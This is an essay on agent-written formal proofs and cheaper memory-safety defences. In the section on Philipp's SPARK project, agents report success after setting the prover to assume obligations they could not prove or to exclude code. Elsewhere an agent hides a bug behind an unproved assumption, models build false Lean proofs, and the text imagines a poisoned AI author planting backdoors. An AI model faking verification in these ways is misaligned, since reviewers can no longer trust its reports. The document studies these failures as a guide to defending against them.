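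The bug in `grep` was simpler. The program reads text into a 1,024-byte buffer. If it had read 1,023 bytes without reaching the end of a line, it tried to read zero more bytes, received zero, treated that as the end of the file, and silently ignored the remaining text.

None of the 11 bugs is a buffer overflow. Rust might have prevented the `freeproc` bug if the field had been stored inside its lock, but most of the others, including the one in `grep`, would have remained after a translation into safe Rust.

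### What the people did

The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of proof and specification, and tools generated the rest. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 6,058 prompts, typically about 13 words long. They paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus rent for some large servers. Paying by the token would have cost much more. Their agents read 174 billion tokens. The agents that rewrote Bun read less than half as many, and that work cost about $165,000 at list prices.

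Agents were good at proving functions correct once somebody had settled the specification and the ownership of shared data, but they were poor at finding good abstractions. In the file system, for example, they described every operation in terms of raw bytes on the disk, and the proofs became too complicated to finish. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them define files and directories first, and the agents then completed the work.

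Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to its goal. The usual remedy was to discard the work and start again with a more precise request. In one difficult case, two other agents reviewed an agent's plan for a proof. After about ten rounds of review, the agent finished the proof in two hours, having earlier spent two days failing to plan it.

Supervision was also needed to catch results that only looked successful. One agent changed xv6's code and added an unproved assumption, which hid a bug the agent hadn't noticed. Late in the project, an agent mentioned that the theorem about surviving crashes assumed a brand-new disk after every reboot, so the theorem did not cover saved data. An agent had already recorded this in a long design document, but nobody had read the whole document.

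So the 102 days were the work of two unusually well-qualified people. Kaashoek co-wrote xv6, and both of them had verified file systems before.

### From 6,657 lines to 185,000

The size and speed of the xv6 project give a rough idea of what a larger one would need:

1,597,440 lines of proof ÷ 6,657 lines of code ≈ 240 lines of proof per line of code

6,657 lines of code ÷ 102 days ≈ 65 lines of code per day

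At that pace, verifying a program of 185,000 lines, roughly the size of curl, would take about 2,800 days, or nearly eight years. The proof would be about 44 million lines long.

This estimate is too pessimistic in some ways. Only about 725,000 of the 1.6 million lines concern the xv6 kernel itself. The rest include the framework, which other projects can reuse, and proofs about user programs. A program like curl doesn't manage interrupts or page tables, so its proof could start from a simpler model of the computer. More agents could work in parallel, and models are still improving.

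In other ways it is too optimistic. xv6 is small and changes little, and its developers wrote it for students to read. It follows the conventions of Unix, which are decades old and well understood. curl has to handle many network protocols and relies on other people's libraries for part of its work. Changing a specification that many proofs share was the slowest part of the xv6 project, and a larger program has more shared specifications.

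Another recent project went far more slowly. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) verified parts of liblzma, a widely used C compression library. The agents took 70 days to prove its 338-line main decoding function, or about five lines a day. At that rate, curl would take more than a century.

| Code | Lines of code | Lines of proof and specification | Lines per line of code | What the proof covers |
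|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 7,500 of C | 200,000 | 27 | The C code matches its specification |
| xv6 | 6,657 of C and assembly | 1.6 million | 240 | The machine code's effect on the console |
| liblzma's main decoding function | 338 of C | 183,268 | 542 | Memory safety and part of correctness |
| Microsoft's SymCrypt | 16,680 of Rust | 237,160 | 14 | Memory safety, no panics, match with the standards |

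The liblzma figure is high partly because C expands macros before compilation, which turns the 338 lines into 1,934. One macro appears 32 times in the expanded function and makes up about 65% of its compiled form. The agents had to prove each copy separately. In the 28 files that hold most of the proof, about 42% of the lines belong to blocks that agents repeated word for word. Better organisation would presumably make the proof much shorter.

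SymCrypt's low figure is encouraging for anyone planning to translate code first and verify it afterwards. But cryptographic functions don't involve devices or competing threads, so the table can't show how much of the saving is due to Rust.

### Old code has no specification

Most old C functions come without a specification, and a proof needs one for nearly every function.

Agents can write many of these specifications without people having to check them. In the xv6 proof, the specifications of individual functions only help to prove the main theorem. If an agent gets one wrong in a way that matters to that theorem, Rocq rejects the proof. People still have to check the main theorem and the definitions it depends on, which take up 4,627 lines, not counting the RISC-V model.

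A part of a program, such as liblzma's decoder, has no console output to check against, so Shlyakhtun and colleagues reviewed every function's specification themselves. They wrote a mathematical model of the decoder that a computer can run, then recorded real runs of the C program in a debugger and compared each call with the model. This comparison led to six corrections before the corresponding proofs began.

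Liu, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?*, used a model to generate specifications from a Java program's tests and recorded results, without its code. They withheld the code mainly so that companies could keep their code private. This also prevents the model from copying mistakes directly from the code, although a recorded result may itself be wrong. Early findings suggest that a model can write useful specifications from tests.

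Specifications for separation logic are harder to write. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) counts 1,652 errors across 354 functions for which verification failed. About 23% were syntax or type errors. Another 71% were practical errors, often because the specification lacked ownership facts that VeriFast needed at some step.

A more modest aim is to exclude only run-time errors. Preguss, a tool that *SpecSyn* (2026) uses for comparison, finds the places where a run-time error might occur and uses them to guide the specifications. *FM-Agent* (2026) instead gives up the guarantee that a proof checker provides, and has models write specifications and reason about whether the code meets them. This works on systems too large for any automatic verifier and has found bugs that tests missed, but it can't show that no bugs remain.

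### Shared memory and several cores

Concurrent code is harder to specify because the specification must also state what owns each piece of shared data at each moment. Kan and colleagues point out that the usual Rocq benchmarks for AI provers almost entirely omit concurrency and shared, changeable memory. FM-Agent handles only sequential code.

The xv6 proof shows that agents can do most of the work after people have designed the ownership rules. However, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to weaken their memory model and revise the proofs after tests on QEMU produced results that the model ruled out. They had first assumed that every core sees changes to memory in the same order, but processors may delay writes. Their theorem still doesn't cover RISC-V processors that reorder writes more freely.

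### Libraries, devices and awkward C

A verified program usually depends on code and hardware that nobody has verified. One solution is to assume that they behave as described. The liblzma proof, for instance, assumes that C's `malloc` and `free` manage memory correctly.

Tests can expose wrong assumptions about hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small tests on QEMU, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and found 35 differences from their model. In the most serious case, the model's disk carried out requests in the order they arrived, but QEMU's disk could reorder them, so agents had to update the proof of the disk driver.

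Verification tools can also be a barrier, because many support only part of C. Shlyakhtun and colleagues considered SQLite, Lua and Brotli before choosing liblzma, but found them too large or too dependent on unsupported features. They also had to rewrite parts of liblzma, including a loop that the program could enter in the middle, which C allows. Their result therefore applies only to the modified version unless someone shows that the original behaves the same way. Verifying the compiled code avoids this problem, because the compiler turns every C feature into ordinary instructions, but the proofs are longer.

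### The time it takes to check a proof

An agent relies on feedback from the checker, so slow checking slows the rest of its work. A single file in the liblzma proof could take hours to check and use 20 GB of memory. The researchers changed their tools so that an agent could recheck only the part after an edit, and they split large proofs into pieces for different agents to work on. They later had agents look for slow steps, and most of the files those agents worked on became at least 30% faster to check.

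Checking the whole xv6 proof takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. If the time grew in proportion to the code, a program the size of curl would need about 38 hours. More machines would help, and better proofs might too. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent move everything from Rocq to Lean, the proof shrank by about half and checked five times as fast.

Tools that rely on automatic solvers can reject a proof that contains no logical mistake. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* reports that a program can fail verification even though each of its proof obligations passes on its own. The agent then has to reorganise the proof.

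### Proofs that break when the code changes

Any change to verified code can invalidate its proof. Re-verifying seL4 after one change to less than 5% of its code took about a person-year.

The xv6 proof is especially fragile because it refers to compiled bytes, and even a small edit can move functions to new addresses. The agents updated the proof for 26 new versions of the kernel. For the 25 updates that Kaashoek and Zeldovich could measure, the medians were 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest update took 12.2 hours, after a programmer added a check that changed a specification as well as the addresses.

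*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) offers more evidence that many broken proofs need only small repairs. Of 139 proofs that failed after the program was reorganised, 109 worked again once a script added the name of a helper function to one step. Other systems make larger repairs. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system that fixes bugs in a verified compiler and then updates the affected proofs by itself. In *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), OpenAI's Codex repaired proofs about a garbage collector after the collector's design changed, though under close human supervision.

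Design changes remain hard. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found it much easier to get agents to write new proofs than to revise old ones. When they asked an agent to record in every specification which core was running, it began rewriting the whole project and never finished. Routine maintenance now takes little effort, but active development also changes the specifications that a program's functions rely on.

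### Verifying only the critical parts

These obstacles all grow with the size of the program, so it makes sense to verify the parts where a mistake would do the most harm. Good candidates include decoders for files from untrusted sources, cryptographic libraries and compilers. At xv6's pace, a component of 10,000 lines would take about five months.

A verified component needs protection from the rest of the program, because a stray write in unverified C code can corrupt the component's memory and invalidate the proof. If the surrounding code isn't in safe Rust, the component can run as a separate process, and a kernel can keep other programs out of its memory.

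A verified kernel makes that separation much more reliable. Researchers used seL4 on an autonomous helicopter to keep untrusted software from interfering with the critical parts. xv6 has a sandbox in which users can run any program, verified or not. The proof shows that such a program can't damage the kernel and can't change files except through those already open when it starts. The program can still print anything on the console, including a fake command prompt, so the theorem doesn't cover the console's output from then until the next reboot.

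Choosing the critical parts also means guessing where attackers will attack. The best-known attack on liblzma, the 2024 backdoor, came in through the library's build and release process, so a proof of the decoder's source code would not have stopped it.

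## What can still be wrong with code that has been proved correct?

Code that has been proved correct can still misbehave if its specification is wrong or incomplete, or if the compiler, processor or proof checker is faulty. It may also leak secrets through its running time, or depend on other code that nobody has proved correct. Developers have run into nearly all of these problems in the past year, often in projects where every proof had succeeded.

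### 77,700 lines of security software

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote and verified security software at the German company secunet, including encryption and hash functions, a certificate authority, a chat client and programs for the network protocols TLS, SSH and IKEv2. The agents worked in SPARK, the version of Ada built for verification. They ran on GPT-5.5 at first and then switched to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, with no visible change in quality. A person chose the general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs.

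Agents wrote all but 1,800 of the collection's 77,700 lines of code, and the SPARK prover proved all 49,280 proof obligations. Most of these proofs show only that the code has no run-time errors, which is the silver level on AdaCore's scale. The prover also showed that the code computes the right results for the hash functions, AES encryption, one key-agreement method and a few other parts, but not for the network protocols or the encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

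Philipp estimates that this took 20 to 40 times less human time than verification by hand. The estimate comes from a single comparison. A junior developer had needed about six weeks to write a similar version of FrodoKEM and prove it free of run-time errors, while the agents needed about six hours of supervision:

6 weeks × 40 hours ÷ 6 hours = 40

The lower figure of 20 allows for the time spent on review and on the agents' instructions. An experienced developer might have been much faster than the junior one, and FrodoKEM may not be typical, so Philipp calls the comparison only illustrative. The absolute figures are more useful. ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and a prototype of SSH together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees.

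### Two defects that passed every proof

FrodoKEM spreads the bits of a secret message over 64 numbers. The smallest version has a 128-bit message, so each number carries two bits. The larger versions have 192-bit and 256-bit messages and need three and four bits per number, but the agent's code always used two. The proof still succeeded, because writing too few bits per number causes no overflow or access outside the array. The code also passed the official test vectors (published inputs with their correct outputs) for the smallest version. Only the vectors for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

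The other defect was in SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. After two computers have agreed on a shared secret, each derives several keys from it. The standard prescribes

key = HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

but the agent wrote

key = HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

Here ‖ joins pieces of data end to end, K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the opening messages, and X is a letter that differs for each key. Both formulas use the same pieces, fit in the same buffers and return a key of the same length. The proof obligations covered the buffers and lengths but not the order of the pieces, because nobody had put the formula into the specification.

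The agent's program seemed to connect to OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, because the opening steps depend on H but not on the derived keys. The first encrypted packet then failed because the two sides had different keys. Two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and worked together. A fuller specification might not have helped, because if the agent had misread the standard and written the transposed formula into both the code and the specification, the proof would have succeeded.

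### Obligations that the agent avoided

Philipp's agents sometimes reported proofs they had not completed. In the first version of ML-KEM, the agent could not prove some obligations, so it set the prover to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and the agent's instructions now forbid this. The agent later marked code in many places as outside the proof, which had the same effect.

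A complete ban on excluding code would not work, because some code, such as the code that handles network communication, has to stay outside the proof. Philipp therefore relies on the written instructions and on human review. An automatic tool could at least list every assumption and exclusion for the reviewer. Without such a list, "all obligations proved" may mean only that the agent removed the ones it couldn't prove.

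### A compression library with a proof

zlib is a C library that compresses data for countless other programs. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works for the non-profit that develops Lean, had Claude produce a version in Lean called lean-zip. CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, counts about 660 AI sessions and 653 accepted changes in two months. The AI first wrote a readable version and ran zlib's existing tests on it, as de Moura describes. It then stated and proved theorems about the code, and went on to write a faster version that it would prove equivalent to the first.

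The main theorem is that for any data smaller than 1 GiB, at every compression level,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

The size limit is a side effect of how the AI built the proof. A later wording on Lean's website lets the caller choose the limit.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes a programmer's attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent testing the code would not know it was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, used tools that detect bad memory accesses, and wrote 48 attack files modelled on old zlib flaws. In 105.8 million runs it found no memory error in lean-zip's own code. This is a very good result for a compression library. The maintainers of zlib, which is written in C, were still fixing buffer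 overflows in 2026, and their page *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists one that could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer.

The agent did find two bugs outside the verified code. One was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, and the extra 24 held its own records. The largest possible n on a 64-bit machine is 2⁶⁴ − 1, which gives

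24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

and this wraps round to 23. The runtime would reserve 23 bytes and then read a whole file into them. A 156-byte ZIP file that claimed to contain data of that size was enough to cause the overflow. Lean's developers fixed it within days, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026).

The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which no theorems covered. This code used the size recorded in an archive without checking it, so a tiny file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

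### What a round trip leaves open

The round-trip theorem covers only data that lean-zip has compressed itself. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy the equation, although they compress nothing and can't read zlib files. A compressor and a decompressor that share a misunderstanding of the format, like the two copies of the SSH program, would also satisfy it. Evidence that lean-zip reads real zlib files must come from other sources, such as zlib's own tests.

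An attacker's file may not be the output of any compressor. The theorem would allow the decompressor to crash on such a file or return nonsense. Lean's rules prevent memory errors in code written purely in Lean, but not crashes.

A specification can describe the format more closely. In ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer describes writing a decoder in Lean for a newer compression format, Zstandard. The decoder moves through a table of numbered states, each of which produces one symbol and determines which states can come next. AI models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of any table that the program builds:

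- The table has the right size.
- Each symbol has the right number of states for how often it occurs.
- Every step leads to a state that exists.
- For each symbol and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

The third property means the decoder can't go outside the table, whatever the file contains. But a table with the same states in a different order could have all four properties and still decode real files wrongly. The programmer also tests the code on three sample tables from the Zstandard standard, which would reveal a wrong order.

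Sometimes the standard is incomplete. Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* discusses cases that the standard for zlib's compression method leaves unspecified, so two decoders can follow the standard and still treat the same file differently.

### A wrong constant in a specification

People make mistakes in specifications too. The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library in Rust. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) identifies an error in its specification of ML-KEM. One step of ML-KEM takes a number y of d bits, multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round this way, a program adds half the divisor before it divides and drops the remainder:

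(3,329 × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) ÷ 2ᵈ

The specification added 1,664 when it should have added 2ᵈ⁻¹. Adding 1,664 is correct for the reverse step, which divides by 3,329. When y is 0 and d is 4, the result should be 0, but the specification gives 1,664 ÷ 16 = 104.

The Rust code was correct, so a proof that it matched this specification should have failed. Nobody noticed because the build process accepted the relevant part of the proof without checking it. Symbolic Software also found a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. The build accepted this too, because its default settings skipped slow proofs.

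Symbolic Software was publicly quarreling with Cryspen at the time, but anyone can repeat the arithmetic. On the day Symbolic Software published these findings, Cryspen's chief research scientist had written that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) also states that every change to the library must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, which is hard to reconcile with a build that skips some of the proofs.

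The two sides agree that most bugs are in the code around the proofs. Bhargavan also worked on HACL*, an older verified library, whose developers found mistakes in its specifications twice in nine years. Users more often found bugs in the about 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany its 135,000 lines of generated code. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026), who works at Symbolic Software, counts 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification in Cryspen's libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, and four were in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but the two projects differ a good deal in how clearly they document what they have proved and in whether they rerun the proofs automatically.

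### Compilers and proof checkers

Philipp's proofs are about SPARK source code, so a compiler bug could still break the program. The xv6 proof covers the compiled bytes but relies on a model of the hardware. Translators such as Hax are another possible source of error. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies three classes of mismatch between Rust programs and Hax's versions of them.

Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text function in Lean whose compiled code could give a different answer from its mathematical definition. For one extreme input, the definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole text. Together these results prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The security firm used this to make Lean accept a few lines as a proof of Fermat's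 Last Theorem. The trick needs an optional feature that lets a proof rely on compiled code, and Lean reports the use of that feature when someone asks for a theorem's assumptions.

Bugs in the proof checker itself are more worrying, because that list may show nothing unusual. Lean's developers fixed several in July and August 2026. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) describes a published "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Both Lean's checker and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), nanoda didn't have the same bug. The person who wrote the false proof had built it to exploit a separate bug in nanoda as well.

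AI models are finding many of these flaws. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol helped find one of the July bugs. In August an OpenAI researcher reported other bugs that the company's internal models had found or used to construct false proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) notes that one of these proofs also got past nanoda, although the developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, would have rejected it. De Moura said in July that "this is going to keep happening" because AIs are so good at exploiting such bugs.

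These bugs matter when whoever writes a proof, human or AI, may be trying to get a false statement accepted. They don't make ordinary proofs in Lean doubtful, because these false proofs had to be built deliberately, and an honest author is very unlikely to write one by accident. Developers can also check their old proofs again after each fix.

### Leaks through running time

Suppose a server checks a 16-byte code that shows a message is genuine. If it compares the bytes one by one and stops at the first difference, it takes slightly longer when more of the first bytes are right. An attacker who can measure this precisely can guess one byte at a time, which takes at most

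16 × 256 = 4,096 tries,

instead of up to 2¹²⁸. A version that always compares all 16 bytes gives exactly the same answers, so a specification of the answers can't tell the two versions apart.

Cryptographers write code whose running time doesn't depend on secrets. Bhargavan warns that compilers sometimes undo this by putting back branches the programmer avoided, and Cryspen gives no formal guarantee against timing leaks in the compiled program. Philipp had the agents run two timing tools on some of the cryptographic code and treated a suspicious result as a failed test, but the tools can miss a leak that doesn't appear in the runs they examine. De Moura argues for also proving constant running time, which requires a specification that covers branches and memory accesses as well as results.

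### A faulty or compromised AI author

An AI model may write a vulnerability by mistake or because someone made it do so. De Moura warns that an attacker who poisons a model's training data, or takes over the service that provides the model, could plant subtle flaws in every program the model writes. The attacker could also study a project's tests and design the flaws to pass them.

Memory safety offers little protection against a deliberate backdoor. Suppose a program is supposed to install only software updates with a valid signature, but its author has made it also accept any update containing one secret 32-byte value. The program can be written entirely in safe Rust, and a fuzzer that guesses at random has practically no chance of finding the secret value.

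Whether a proof would expose the flaw depends on the specification. Compare these two requirements:

valid signature ⇒ the program accepts the update

the program accepts the update ⇒ valid signature

The flawed program can be proved to meet the first requirement but not the second, because it violates the second. A compromised author that also writes the specification could leave out the second line. A reader has a fair chance of noticing that half of a two-line specification is missing, but a much smaller chance of finding one odd condition in thousands of lines of code.

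The specification must also cover everything the program might do besides returning a result. A Rust function that meets both requirements could still send a copy of each update to a third party, unless the specification or the surrounding system forbids it.

A dishonest author can attack the proof checker as well. Lean's developers recommend checking untrusted proofs with a separate tool called comparator. The first July bug did not affect comparator, but the bug behind the Collatz "disproof" did. Using several independent checkers makes an attack harder, because a false proof has to pass all of them. De Moura also wants the checker to come from a different supplier than the AI, since a company that provides both has a conflict of interest.

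### Checking the specification

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes that the verifier check the code against its specification while people check the specification itself. This is practical when the specification is short, as with the 308 lines for ML-KEM in Microsoft's SymCrypt. But reading alone is not enough, since the wrong constant in Cryspen's specification was a single number in a public file and stayed there for 18 months.

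A specification that a computer can run is easier to check, because developers can run test vectors on it. One run with y equal to 0 would have exposed Cryspen's error. Cryspen did use test vectors, but ran them on the Rust code, which was correct. Senjak (2018), who wrote a formal description of zlib's compression method, pointed out that nobody can verify such a description and tested it on a standard collection of files instead. But test vectors cover only the cases somebody chose. The FrodoKEM mistake would have gone unnoticed if Philipp had used only the test vectors for the smallest version.

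Developers can also look for a bad program that meets the specification. For example, two functions that return their input unchanged satisfy a round-trip theorem, so the theorem doesn't require either function to change its input. Restating a specification in another tool sometimes reveals errors too. De Moura reports that researchers found an inconsistency that two other tools had missed in an earlier verification of Rabia, a method for keeping servers in agreement.

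Tests against independent programs caught the SSH mistake, and Philipp ran similar tests with OpenSSL and strongSwan. These tests mostly exchange ordinary messages, so they reveal little about how the code handles hostile ones, and a new format has no independent program to test against. Philipp suggests having several agents write programs from the same standard and comparing the results. But agents with similar training may misread the same sentence in the same way.

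Philipp would also like standards bodies to publish a formal specification alongside each standard's text and test vectors. Agents could then prove their code against the official specification, and a transposed field would make the proof fail. But a mistake in that specification would spread to every program proved against it, and comparing those programs with one another would not reveal it.

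## Would other defences do the job at lower cost?

Developers can make a C program much safer without translating it or proving it correct. They can compile it with extra checks, run it on hardware that checks pointers, confine it so that a break-in does little damage, or use AI to find bugs for people to fix. curl's developers rely mainly on fixing bugs that AI finds, and Stenberg rules out a rewrite.

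### The case for leaving old code alone

Stenberg argues that writing the code was never the hard part. curl's developers fixed more than 200 bugs in the roughly three weeks that one AI conversion took, and neither of the two AI-made versions has those fixes. curl also runs on more systems than Rust supports, and its maintainers aren't Rust experts.

Old code also contains steps that look odd but are there for a reason. For example, some people type a numerical internet address with a dot at the end, such as `192.168.0.1.`. The function curl relied on to recognise numerical addresses rejected the dot, so curl treated the address as a name and applied looser rules to the server's security certificate. Since June 2026, curl has removed the dot before checking the address. Rust's standard address parser also rejects the dot, so a translator who used it and left out this step would bring the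 flaw back. The right behaviour is also a matter of judgement, since Stenberg has heard from a user who expected an error.

A test can record a lesson like this, and Stenberg calls the specification curl's developers have built up "perfect". The argument is stronger for projects with fewer tests, but even Bun's large test suite missed some regressions.

Memory errors made up only 17% of curl's vulnerabilities in 2026, but the latest two flaws that curl's developers rated "high" severity, from 2023 and 2026, were both memory errors. The developers have given only three flaws that rating since 2021.

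The 2026 flaw is a use after free. During an upload, a malicious server ends the transfer in an unusual way. curl closes the transfer but keeps a pointer to its handle, the record that describes it, and the application then frees the handle. As curl shuts down, it reserves memory for incoming data. This can be the memory the handle used to occupy, in which case the server's data fills it. When curl follows the old pointer to find the address of a function, it gets an address supplied by the attacker. Stenberg thinks a real attack would be extremely difficult and would most likely just crash curl. The flaw is still a useful test of the other defences, none of which requires rewriting curl in another language.

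### Compilers that add the missing checks

Fil-C is a compiler that makes ordinary C and C++ memory-safe. It gives each pointer an address, which the program can read and change, and a hidden capability, which records the memory that the pointer may use (Alden 2025, *Fil-C*).

Suppose a pointer refers to a 16-byte buffer at addresses 1,000 to 1,015. The program can add 16 to the pointer, as C allows, but the capability still covers only the original 16 bytes. If the program then writes to address 1,016, Fil-C stops it.

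Fil-C marks freed objects, so any later access also stops the program. A garbage collector prevents the memory from being reused until no pointer to it remains. In the curl attack, the server's data could therefore never end up in the old handle's memory, and curl would crash when it tried to use the old pointer.

Fil-C keeps the capabilities in a hidden block, which it reserves when a program first stores a pointer in an object. The block is as large as the object, so structures that contain pointers need twice the memory. Fil-C's *InvisiCaps* puts the slowdown at about four times in bad cases. Alden used a version of the command shell Bash compiled with Fil-C and noticed no difference, but Bash spends most of its time waiting for other programs. Reboot's Rust interpreters slowed down far less.

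Many programs need few or no source changes to work with Fil-C, and its website lists CPython, OpenSSH and Emacs among those that work. But every library a program uses also needs recompiling, and Alden reports that Fil-C code couldn't be linked with Rust. Fil-C had only one active developer when Alden wrote in October 2025, which is a risk for anyone who plans to depend on it for years.

Bounds-safety extensions are a more limited approach. In the version that Apple developed for the Clang compiler, programmers state which variable holds an array's length:

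```c
void fill(int *__counted_by(n) a, size_t n, int v);
```

The compiler then checks each access against n and stops the program if the access is out of bounds. A translator needs much the same information to write a Rust slice, but developers can add it one file at a time and keep the code in C. The extension wouldn't stop the curl attack because it doesn't track when memory is freed.

Hardened C++ libraries add similar checks to standard containers such as growable arrays. Developers usually only have to change a compiler setting to turn the checks on, and they slow programs down little enough that Google uses them on its servers. The checks don't protect code that uses raw pointers.

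### Hardware that checks pointers

Memory tagging gives each block of memory a small number, called a tag, and puts the same tag in the pointer to that block. The processor compares the two tags at every access, and the program crashes if they differ. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes how this stops both main kinds of memory error. Neighbouring blocks get different tags, so an overflow fails as soon as it reaches the next block. When the system reuses freed memory, it changes the tag, so an old pointer no longer matches.

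Each of Arm's tags has four bits and covers 16 bytes (128 bits), so storing the tags takes about 3% of the memory they protect. Four bits allow only 16 different tags, so if the system chooses a new tag at random, an old pointer has a 1 in 16 chance of matching it. An attack that needs two such matches has a 1 in 256 chance of working, and each failure crashes the program and leaves a record.

Attackers are more likely to succeed if they learn the tags. Apple points to research showing that tags leak on Google's Pixel phones, where tagging is an option for people at high risk. Apple's design adds protection against such leaks. It also uses memory allocators that keep different types of data apart, so a block of downloaded data would be less likely to end up where a handle used to be.

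Memory Integrity Enforcement is on by default in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, where it covers the kernel and more than 70 other processes. According to Apple, it needs an A19 or M5 processor or later. App developers can turn on memory tagging without rewriting their code, but one developer complains in *Xcode 26.x + iOS 26.x MTE Compatibility Feedback* (2026) that it crashes valid code. The crashes could also come from memory errors that nobody had noticed.

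Tagging makes attacks harder but doesn't remove the errors they depend on. Apple's security team tried to rebuild earlier attacks to beat the new system, and none worked. But in May 2026, three people with AI help got past the protection on an M5 in five days, using two bugs, according to ironPeak's *Pardon MIE?* (2026).

Some errors still get through, such as an overflow within a single block. Suppose a record holds a 16-byte name followed by a flag that marks the user as an administrator. If a program writes a 17-byte name, the last byte overwrites the flag, and the processor does not detect the error because the whole record has one tag. Fil-C would miss this too, since its limits apply to whole objects. Safe Rust would catch it because it checks the write against the length of the name field.

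CHERI, a processor design from Cambridge University and the research institute SRI International, builds capabilities like Fil-C's into the hardware. Its pointers are twice the usual width and include the limits of the memory they can access, and the processor rejects forged pointers. Fil-C's developers argue that capabilities are safer than tags because each pointer is tied to a range of memory, so there is no tag to guess. CHERI needs new chips, changes to programs that assume a pointer fits into 64 bits, and extra software to stop use after free. So far it has mainly reached research boards and small embedded chips.

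### Sandboxes

A sandbox runs risky code with as little access as possible. Browsers, for example, run each website's code in a process that can't open the user's files directly. Firefox also confines some C libraries to their own region of memory within a process.

Sandboxes leave memory errors in place but limit what an attacker gains from them. If an attacker took over a sandboxed curl, they could still steal the file it was uploading, but they would need a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer.

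Developers have to divide the program into parts that communicate through a narrow interface, and passing data between those parts takes time, as it did with Google's GIF decoder.

| Defence | What it stops | Main costs | Changes to the source | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fil-C | Access outside an object, use after free | Up to about 4 times slower, more memory | Few or none, but all libraries need recompiling | Some Linux programs |
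| Bounds-safety extensions | Overflows through annotated pointers | Run-time checks | Annotations | Apple's C code |
| Hardened C++ libraries | Bad positions in standard containers | Small slowdown | Usually none | Google's servers, among others |
| Memory tagging | Most overflows into other objects, most use after free | New chips, about 3% of tagged memory | Usually none | Recent Apple devices, optional on Pixels |
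| CHERI | Access outside an object, use after free with extra software | New chips, wider pointers | Code that assumes a pointer's size | Research boards, small embedded chips |
| Sandboxing | The spread of an attack | Slower communication between parts | Dividing the program | Browsers and phones |

Except for sandboxing, these defences mostly turn an attack into a crash, as Rust's bounds checks do. Rust has an advantage with use-after-free errors, because its compiler rejects most of them before the program ships. With Fil-C or tagging, these errors may crash the program while somebody is using it.

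### Finding and fixing bugs one at a time

AI systems have made bug-finding much more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in version 148 of Firefox. Claude Mythos Preview led to 271 in version 150, according to a Mozilla post quoted in Schneier (2026), *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*.

*AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the finders' report that three of the twelve flaws were introduced between 1998 and 2000. Others had audited OpenSSL for two decades and fuzzed it for millions of processor hours without finding them. This weakens the argument that old code is safe because people have already found most of its flaws.

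Fixing bugs is now the slow part. Anthropic scans open-source projects with its models and publishes running totals. Openwall (2026) records that by 22 May it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities, of which 97 had patches. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629. Over those 164 days, that is

(5,087 − 1,596) ÷ 164 ≈ 21 reports a day

(629 − 97) ÷ 164 ≈ 3 patches a day.

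The number of reports without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers had hardly had time to fix some of the newest ones, and Anthropic probably misses fixes that they don't announce. But the gap is large, with only one patch for every seven reports.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Results from curl provide an outside check. In November, Stenberg's team received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's scanner. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the remaining report had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

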